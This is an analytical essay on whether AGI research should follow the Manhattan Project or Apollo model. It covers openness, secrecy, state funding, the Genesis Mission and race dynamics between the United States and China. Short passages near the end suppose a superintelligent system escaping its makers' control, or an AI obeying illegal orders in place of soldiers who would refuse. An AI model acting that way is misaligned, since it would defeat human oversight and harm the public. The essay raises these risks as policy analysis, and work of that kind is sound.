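# Should AI Research Be Run Like the Manhattan Project or the Space Race? The Case for Open Publication and Its Limits

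## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the forms of openness in AI

People debating how a country should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite two American programmes: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. In each, the state poured money and talent into one technical goal on a deadline. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans at every kind of mental work. Chessen and Martell (2025) replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo would be a better model. Other researchers want neither kind of crash programme. They argue that many separate groups can do the research with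 modest means, publish what they find, and together make faster progress than any secret effort.

The dispute is partly about how to organise research and partly about how much of it to publish, and people who use the historical analogies tend to answer both questions at once. Separating the questions requires some facts about the two programmes and about how developers make AI models.

### The Manhattan Project

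In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that he believed Germany was already supporting the research. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, traces three years of small commitments from that letter to 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants. By then the Army was in command, having set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort a month later. Scientists now played a supporting role in what Gosling calls a construction enterprise.

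A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235. Engineers had to make plutonium in a reactor or separate uranium-235, which is 0.7% of natural uranium, from the nearly identical uranium-238. Nobody knew which process would work in time, so Groves built plants for several at once, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and skipped the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally run first. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons.

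The historian Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that the project made roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and he estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand of them at most, and nearly everyone else built or ran plants.

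The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, against an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to Stine (2009) in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison written for the US Congressional Research Service. Stine notes that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while still uninformed about the project.

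Groves compartmentalised the work, so that each person learned only what their task required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Scientists disliked this, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where his senior staff could talk across specialities, an exception that, as the Nuclear Museum puts it, stayed "inside the fence". Many other workers found out what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. The secrecy was never complete; the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* in 2014. Gosling thinks the secrecy also helped Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, a benefit that had nothing to do with Germany.

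The Manhattan Project tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The test, named Trinity, released energy equivalent to about 18,600 tons of TNT. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Germany, the rival whose progress had justified the haste, ended the war little nearer to a bomb than when it began. On 12 August the US government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account that left out the essential secrets. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project on 1 January 1947.

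### Apollo

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957. Congress responded the following year by creating a civilian space agency, NASA. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into space, and President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon. The next month he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man there and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. In that speech he warned of "very heavy costs" and advised declining at once if the country was not ready to bear them (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*), a choice Congress was never offered when it funded the Manhattan Project.

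Congress accepted, and Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years. NASA's own staff rose from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, a small part of a total workforce that Fox Business puts at 400,000 in *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). The programme had a published budget, and anyone with a television could watch its flights. Chessen and Martell describe it as public, civilian and "whole-of-society", with scholarships and school programmes attached. They also point out that it produced dual-use (civilian and military) technology, such as better guidance and propulsion. But someone could follow every mission without learning how to make a Saturn V engine.

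Estimates of Apollo's cost differ because analysts count different expenses. Stine uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Most of the difference between the two totals is spending on ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

Spending peaked in 1966, three years before Apollo 11 landed, then fell and did not recover. The last of the six landings was in December 1972. NASA then told Congress in its 1973 budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and that the programme needed no funding for fiscal 1974.

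### The 0.4% figure

Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology, which Congress expanded after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Her comparison is the source of a number that recurs throughout the AI debate.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy technology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
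| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of gross domestic product (GDP), peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The 0.4% figure for the bomb project is right, but Stine's notes wrongly give 1946 as the peak year. Monthly accounts from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which a reader copied out beneath Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. US GDP was somewhat over $200 billion in both years, so the project's share was about 0.4% in 1944 and about 0.1% in 1946.

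The figure of 0.4% of GDP is also for a single peak year. The Manhattan Project spent over two-fifths of its money in 1944 alone. Chessen and Martell write that both programmes took about 0.4% of GDP "annually", and equate this with $100 billion today, which overstates the average annual cost of either one. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe the figure as a peak and scale it to about $80 billion a year at the GDP of their time. They thought a project of that size would be effectively beyond the private sector, but the largest technology companies' spending on AI has since made that judgement out of date.

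### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers build it with data, methods and compute (the computing power for training, testing and running models), and the result is a set of numbers called weights.

To build a language model, a developer collects text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, filters it, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a loss, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about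 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The software works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic this takes at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also the figure Meta reported. The company ran the job on as many as 16,000 specialised chips.

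After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when it receives a high score from a human rater, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A laboratory's methods include the design of the function, the recipe for filtering data, the settings of the training run and the scoring rules of post-training. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

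Data, methods and weights are information, so a developer can share them with the whole world at almost no cost. Compute is machinery and electricity, which cannot be shared by publishing. A spy who took the bomb drawings out of Los Alamos in 1945 gave his government information, but it still needed plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Most of the Manhattan Project's half-million people had worked on that production. Published weights differ from those drawings because they are the product of the expensive stage, the training run. Meta needed up to 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, but it also published a compressed version that runs on a single server with eight. Anyone who downloads the model avoids the cost of that training run, but would still have to pay to train a better one.

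### The layers of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. He concludes that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". Each dimension is also a matter of degree. He remarks that even the most open laboratory of the day could have gone further by putting live microphones in its meeting rooms.

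For current models, the layers that matter most are papers, code, data, weights, capabilities and safety findings, and each gives outsiders something different. A paper describes a method, which a reader with enough skill and compute can try to repeat. Code saves that reader time and supplies details that papers leave out. Training data lets outsiders see what the model learned from and check, for instance, whether it included test questions. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, alter it and study its internals without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

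Openness about capabilities can mean publishing test results or letting the public use the model through a paid service. Rivals can learn from either that something is possible, but not how to do it. Similarly, every government learned from President Truman's announcement after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work, but learned very little about separating uranium. A company can also publish its safety findings, which cover misuse, failures and safeguards, while withholding everything else. Structured access falls between public release and secrecy, and lets outsiders use or study a model on agreed conditions while the developer keeps the weights.

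Three models from 2023 to 2025 show how the layers come apart.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a closed model that outsiders can use only through the company's service. When Bostrom was writing, researchers at the big technology companies regularly published their latest work. OpenAI, however, withheld GPT-4's size, design, training data, compute and training method from its technical report, citing competition and safety. It was fairly open about capabilities and safety findings, publishing detailed scores on professional exams and a long account of what testers found when they tried to get harmful answers out of the model.

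Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights. Meta's own licence requires the very largest companies to get special permission. Meta also published a long paper on the design, the hardware and the training process. It did not release the training data, so nobody outside the company can inspect that data or rebuild the model from scratch.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 with its weights, training code, data, and snapshots from different points in training. An outside group with enough compute could repeat the whole training process. But the model was well short of the frontier. The institute compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI models that were by then old or small.

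People call both Llama and OLMo "open", but they differ greatly. Llama is more useful to someone who wants to run a capable model on private hardware, while OLMo is more useful to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does.

### Three questions inside the analogies

A call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" combines answers to three separate questions: who pays for the work and directs it, who may know the results, and whether the work has a defined endpoint.

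The Manhattan Project and Apollo were funded and directed in the same way. The state paid, set the goal and was the only customer, although private firms did much of the labour; DuPont and Tennessee Eastman, for example, worked for Groves as contractors. Yet the programmes were close to opposites in secrecy, even though their spending peaked at the same share of GDP. State funding therefore does not determine whether research is secret, and neither does private funding, since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and Meta gave Llama's away. Levin and Maas similarly define a Manhattan-scale AI effort by massive funding and strategic urgency. Their definition does not require sequestering scientists at a remote site, and a government could instead back private companies in secret.

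AI differs most from both precedents in lacking a clear finish line. Stine attributes much of the difference between her cases to this factor. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and everyone could recognise when it had been met. Energy research had several conflicting goals (diverse supply, commercial viability, a cleaner environment), and its eventual customers were private buyers who could refuse the product. It cost more in total than either of the other programmes, and observers have generally judged it less successful. AI also has private customers, and it has a great many uses. Chessen and Martell argue on these grounds that AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology more than a "wonder weapon". Even if AGI is treated as the goal, no event like the Trinity test would settle whether it had been reached, because people who share a definition can still disagree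 over whether a given system meets it.

Researchers also need to know a route to the goal before more money can speed up the work. Levin and Maas suggest that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on in parallel. Physicists had done so by 1942. Reaching the goal eased some of the pressure for secrecy, so the Smyth Report could come out six days after Hiroshima. A secret AI programme with no agreed end would have no comparable date on which to start publishing.

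## The case for a national programme, secret or public

People who want the state to lead AGI development disagree about secrecy. Some want a classified defence project, because they expect advanced AI to decide wars and expect foreign spies to steal it from private companies. Others want a civilian programme that the public can watch and benefit from. Both groups have to explain what a government would add, since private companies built today's frontier models with little state direction.

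### The secret version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a secret project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and predicts that the US government will take charge before companies reach it. He calls the resulting effort "The Project".

Aschenbrenner begins his argument in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The coalition's sensors, aircraft and guided weapons were better than Iraq's, but not unimaginably so. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems working at many times human speed could fit a century of technical progress into a few years.

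The Gulf War supports part of this argument, since it showed that somewhat better weapons can produce a lopsided victory once an army has built them in quantity and learned to use them. But Aschenbrenner's argument also requires better designs to become working weapons very quickly, and factories and field tests may not speed up as much as research does. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could find a way around deterrence, for instance with stealthy drone swarms that destroy a nuclear arsenal before its owner can use it. If nothing like that is possible, a country that comes second in AI could still protect itself, and there would be much less urgency.

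The main argument for secrecy is the risk of theft. A superintelligent model would exist as a file of weights, and Aschenbrenner expects China's intelligence service to make stealing that file its top priority. He doubts that a private company could prevent the theft. Researchers would have to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring and work in rooms designed for classified material, and the state would have to guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, states that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already, though outsiders have no good way to check this.

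The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for a secret AI project, which would have to keep its secrets better. Soviet spies stole the plutonium bomb's design from Los Alamos despite Groves's precautions. The Soviet Union still took four years to build a bomb, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them.

Aschenbrenner rejects open publication for the same reason. If American laboratories released everything, he argues, China would get American superintelligence without having to develop it and could build more computing capacity to exploit it, while terrorists and rogue states would get new weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks openness matters less than people suppose, because costs are rising towards hundreds of billions of dollars and laboratories no longer publish their key methods. He still expects developers to keep releasing models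 a couple of years behind the frontier, and he welcomes that.

Some of his reasons don't depend on the risk of theft. He thinks no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. Democracies control their armies through laws, courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have worked for a long time. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Competition also makes it hard for any one company to slow down, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe.

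Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with the laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without soldiers taking them over. The laboratories and cloud companies might merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This time Congress would appropriate the money openly, and he suggests the Senate confirm the senior officials. Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian products, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner.

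He describes all this as a forecast more than a recommendation. He compares it to early 2020, when American politicians dismissed Covid for weeks and then shut down the country within days, and he expects the AI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Through November 2026 the US government had announced no such project, though two years of his window remain. But he also argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early, so that officials have time to secure the laboratories and learn the subject. A reader who doubts that the project is coming has no reason to accept that recommendation.

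The idea got official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. The commission was asking for the bomb project's money and urgency, but these two main proposals would have left the companies in charge of the work and would not have stopped anyone from publishing or confined researchers to a guarded site.

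### When money buys speed

More money helps only if researchers know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas's theory of when a crash programme for AGI would work starts from a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them simultaneously. Problems that need a series of conceptual breakthroughs, each depending on the one before, have a small surface area, and a thousand more scientists would barely speed up the work. By 1942 the bomb had a large one, because teams could work separately on enriching uranium, on metallurgy and on the explosive lenses that compress a plutonium core.

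Surface area grows as basic research advances. Levin and Maas argue that AGI research may at some point reach a "runway", a period when the main theoretical problems have been solved and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build AGI within several years. As a rough guide, such a project would shorten a wait of more than a decade to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo.

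They expect governments to react abruptly. Before the runway, when no amount of money would buy AGI soon, a state gains little by breaking an agreement to cooperate on AI. Once officials believe that money would buy it, they will also realise that their rivals can reach the same conclusion, and each side may rush to build AGI for fear that the other will. Openness and international agreements could collapse quickly, even if they had looked stable for years. A state might also rush by mistake. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what would now be called AGI when nobody had much idea how to build it.

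In 2020 Levin and Maas considered three scenarios:

- The field is still approaching the runway and needs more basic discoveries first. They thought this the most likely.
- The field is already on the runway, because existing methods will produce AGI if developers add enough weights, data and compute.
- There will be no runway. Progress will look ordinary until one last theoretical discovery suddenly makes AGI possible with hardware that already exists, so a crash programme would never have had anything to spend its money on.

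Their evidence for the first scenario came mostly from how companies and governments were behaving. No AI laboratory had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars, although several technology companies could have afforded one, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state project. They also agreed with *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Halina and Martin, 2019) that the basic science of AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the bomb project.

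Levin and Maas listed six signs that would show the surface area growing. The easiest to judge today is capital intensity, meaning how far progress depends on things money can buy in any quantity, such as chips, rather than on rare talent. They cite an estimate that the compute to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $12 million. Five years later, Chessen and Martell thought a single model might cost $100 billion to train by 2027. Even if that figure proves several times too high, this sign has plainly appeared.

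Another sign is what economists call a production function, which here means a formula for how much progress a given amount of compute, data or training time produces. Developers have one for a model's loss in predicting text, which falls fairly regularly as compute and data grow. They have nothing as reliable for AGI. They can forecast the next model's loss quite well and still not know whether the model will be able to run a research project.

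Feedback is fast in some fields and slow in others. Software can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. A biology experiment may take weeks, and so may a training run to test whether a new model design works at full scale.

Levin and Maas also look for parallelism, meaning several independent approaches to the same obstacle, so that one failure does not stop everything. Groves, for example, had plants working on different ways of making bomb material. The evidence for parallelism in AI is mixed. Many companies compete, but Chessen and Martell complain that private money is heavily concentrated on generative AI built with the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. If that design has a hidden limit, most of the field will run into it together.

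The sign that has appeared least is a roadmap, a list of smaller problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. Nobody can write one while researchers still disagree about the goal.

The last sign is the behaviour of people with inside information. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and gets far more money has probably found a use for it, and a government that turns nationalistic about AI may think the field has reached the runway. Nearly all the evidence of this kind that Levin and Maas relied on in 2020 has since reversed. They mentioned Microsoft's investment of $1 billion over several years in a footnote, because it was remarkable at the time. In 2026 companies contributed $2.5 billion in computing and services to a single government science programme, as a sideline to their main business. Laboratories now keep their best methods to themselves, and American presidents and officials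 talk routinely about winning an AI race.

Together, the signs make the second scenario much more plausible than Levin and Maas found it, though investors might be paying for profitable products that never amount to AGI. The change also weakens the case for a state programme. If more money does speed up progress, companies are already spending on the scale that Levin and Maas expected only of governments, and additional public funds would speed it up less. A government could still add protection from spies, legal powers over land and electricity, and authority to pool the chips of companies that would otherwise compete. These are Aschenbrenner's reasons, and most of them concern control more than speed.

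### The public version

Chessen and Martell think the United States would gain more from an AGI programme modelled on Apollo than from a secret one. They care less about who invents AGI than about who uses it well. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely its economy adopts new technology. A secret project might build a superb system that few hospitals, schools or small businesses would use.

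Adoption depends on trust, and Chessen and Martell offer nuclear power as a warning. They count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years, yet the public came to fear it, partly because people associated reactors with bombs. People could come to fear AGI from a secret military programme in a similar way. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the rising cost of new reactors also held the industry back, and neither came from wartime secrecy. Chessen and Martell also make a more direct objection, that democracy depends on spreading power out and a secret central project would give a few people a great deal of it.

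They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of scale. China plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they say it is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, but China can use a larger number of old chips and run them more efficiently. They also think knowledge of the relevant methods has spread so widely since researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 that trying to restrict it would probably fail and would slow American progress.

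Chessen and Martell give their programme seven aims. The last column of the table compares each aim with smaller measures that governments already know how to use.

| Aim | What it would involve | Without a mega-project |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI through society | Education; local advice for small firms, as farmers get from agricultural extension offices | Education budgets and grants to states |
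| Useful civilian applications | Personalised teaching, health care, better public services, cyber defence | Agencies' ordinary purchasing |
| Research outside the commercial mainstream | Alternatives to the transformer | Research grants |
| Safety and security | Rigorous testing; protecting models from theft | A testing institute; intelligence services helping companies |
| National data infrastructure | Data from robots and records of how experts solve problems | A federal data programme |
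| More energy | Nuclear fission and better grid management | Permits, loans and private investment |
| Diplomacy with China | Presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project | Diplomats |

Energy comes closest to needing an effort on Apollo's scale, because power stations and transmission lines are expensive and slow to build. Security has the strongest case for government involvement, since only a government has an intelligence service. None of the seven clearly needs a single programme with a deadline. Chessen and Martell reply that small, separate initiatives would look cheaper but fail to transform the whole economy. They add that only a federal programme could supply the coordination and basic funding that states and charities would build on.

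That may be true, but it makes their proposal less like Apollo and more like the energy research in Stine's comparison. The seven aims serve schools, hospitals, utilities, researchers and the armed forces, and nobody could announce on a particular day that the country had achieved them.

The diplomatic argument has a similar difficulty. Chessen and Martell hope that a peaceful civilian programme would be less likely to start a militarised race. Apollo was civilian, but Kennedy proposed it to beat the Soviet Union. That race stayed fairly safe partly because it was mostly about prestige, and losing it left the Soviet Union no easier to attack. If Chinese officials think AGI would change the military balance, they will watch what American systems can do and care little about which agency runs the programme.

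### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the nearest American equivalent on 24 November 2025. In his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House cited Apollo as the inspiration in a press release the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

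The order put the Department of Energy in charge, which makes some historical sense because the department and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The department's main task is to build a computing platform for science. Researchers would use the laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses or run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

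Genesis therefore applies AI to science. Its tasks do not include building AGI, although Trump wrote that he also wanted to speed up AI development. The programme is public but not fully open. Its platform will include open datasets alongside proprietary and classified ones, and the order requires strict vetting of users. The Energy Secretary must report to the president every year on the results, including publications.

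The order contains no budget. It uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, so Congress had to provide the money. A year later, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed a combined total of more than $5 billion, and companies had contributed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. But both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft bill would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in 2027. The department was running on the previous year's funding under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December.

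The Senate's figure is less than half of one per cent of Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year for an Apollo-sized effort, and the agencies' whole $5 billion would be 5% if they spent it in a single year. Some of the money may not be new. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it in an interview with Zhang (2026) for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. But he told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting what Genesis could achieve, and that it could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

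The department announced its first projects in July 2026, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, and by October it had 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*. The largest batch of grants that month gave $159 million to 12 projects, or about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, that researchers in San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, and that Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, hopes to cut some chip-design work from months to minutes.

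The Genesis research grants are sensible, but they are organised nothing like Los Alamos. Applicants sent in more than 5,000 proposals, MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports, and the winning teams normally keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post said Washington had gone from owner to tenant since the 1940s, because it owned the bomb project outright but relies partly on companies' technology for Genesis.

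Gil and the heads of the national laboratories have also declined to define success by a single moonshot. Gil's stated goal is to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. The country now spends about $1 trillion a year on it. There is no agreed way to measure that productivity, and many things besides the programme will affect it. Like Chessen and Martell's seven aims, the goal lacks the clear endpoint that Apollo had.

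### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his statement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office serve under him.

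The Super Intelligence Force's main product will be a report, due 120 days after it started work, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in overseeing it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter covers threats to banking, energy, transport, farming and water supplies, and whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not operate as a research laboratory. Trump named no budget when he announced it.

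Even the name suggests more than it should, because Trump's order of 29 September adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for artificial intelligence in general. The Energy Department therefore now awards "super intelligence" grants for work on geothermal wells. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its duties as coordinating investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, protecting American technology from misuse, and dealing with Clayton's group.

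Clayton's group has little in common with Groves's organisation or NASA, which both ran large engineering projects. Its closest counterpart in the history of the bomb may be the Advisory Committee on Uranium of 1939. By Aschenbrenner's account, that committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay and later ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Full-scale work began only in December 1941. Most government committees do not grow into crash programmes, though someone who shares Aschenbrenner's outlook could see the Force as the same slow beginning. Its mandate is to write recommendations, and it has no research to fund. Two Democratic members of Congress have already questioned whether it will produce concrete protections. One of them, Lori Trahan, objected that it has no strategy backed by congressional authority.

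### Sabotage and the logic of a race

The main strategic objection to a secret project is that rivals would try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state would attack a rival's project before it could give that rival permanent dominance. The state could begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power stations or bomb the data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. They want the United States to prepare for it by developing its own means of sabotage, and also to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists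 and make more chips at home.

Aschenbrenner expects attacks too, and sees them as another reason for government control, because only a state can defend a data centre against another state. The threat would remain if companies did the work, since China would have as much to fear from a superintelligent system at OpenAI as from one at the Pentagon. But a declared national project does increase the danger in one respect, because it reveals to every rival what the country intends and where to look.

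Sabotage can deter a rival only if the attacker can notice that a project is close to success and do enough damage to stop it in time. Levin and Maas pointed out that AI work, unlike a bomb factory, can be spread across many sites. Today's largest data centres are easy to spot by satellite, but a photograph does not show whether the people inside have a better training method. A state that is unsure how close its rival has come might attack too early or wait too long. That uncertainty is a problem for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, but it does not make a crash programme any safer.

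Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that racing is a mistake if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the racers' main assumption. A rival that expects to be helpless soon has a reason to start a war now. A system capable of defeating another great power's armed forces would also be very hard for its makers to control, particularly if they had hurried. And whoever did control it could ignore courts, voters and legislatures at home. All three risks grow with the size of the military advantage, while a less than decisive advantage would leave much less reason to race.

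They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, while Levin and Maas think that reaching the runway would create a prisoner's dilemma. A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose each country either races or holds back, and let *R* be the value to a country if both hold back, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race and *S* if it holds back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*, so racing is better whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma *R* is greater than *T*, because even an uncontested race for superintelligence is too dangerous to be worth winning. A country should then hold back if it believes that the other will do so with a probability *q*, where

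*q* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

If, for example, *R* = 10, *T* = 8, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If coming second would be a disaster, so that *S* = −6, the threshold rises to 80%. So two governments that would both prefer to stop may race anyway if each fears defeat enough and cannot see what the other is doing. Inspections would help by raising *q*, which is why Katzke and Futerman favour cooperation that each side can verify.

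The argument is more persuasive about the dangers than about what officials believe. When Clayton took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, he said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make the other risks easier to deal with. In the terms above, he was worried about *S*. Aschenbrenner could add that a country with a long lead can more easily slow down for safety than one with a competitor right behind it. His plan needs that lead to survive both theft and sabotage, which is hard to count on given his own account of security at American laboratories. But the Manhattan Trap applies to companies too, because a private race towards the same system would involve much the same risks. Katzke and Futerman have therefore made a case against racing by anyone, and have left open how a country should organise research that it does decide to pursue.

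### Who would be in command

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one useful. She compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can individually decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. She sees a danger in leaving either decision to one person.

Her comparison weakens Aschenbrenner's case that the state should take over because it has a proven chain of command. For nuclear weapons, that chain ends with one person, the president. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit a president's power to strike first, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Voters can at least remove a president, but not a company's chief executive. But superintelligence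 would give a president far more power to abuse than a chief executive has today, and the checks Aschenbrenner relies on were designed for governments that need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. An AI system might do their work, and nobody can count on it to refuse an illegal order.

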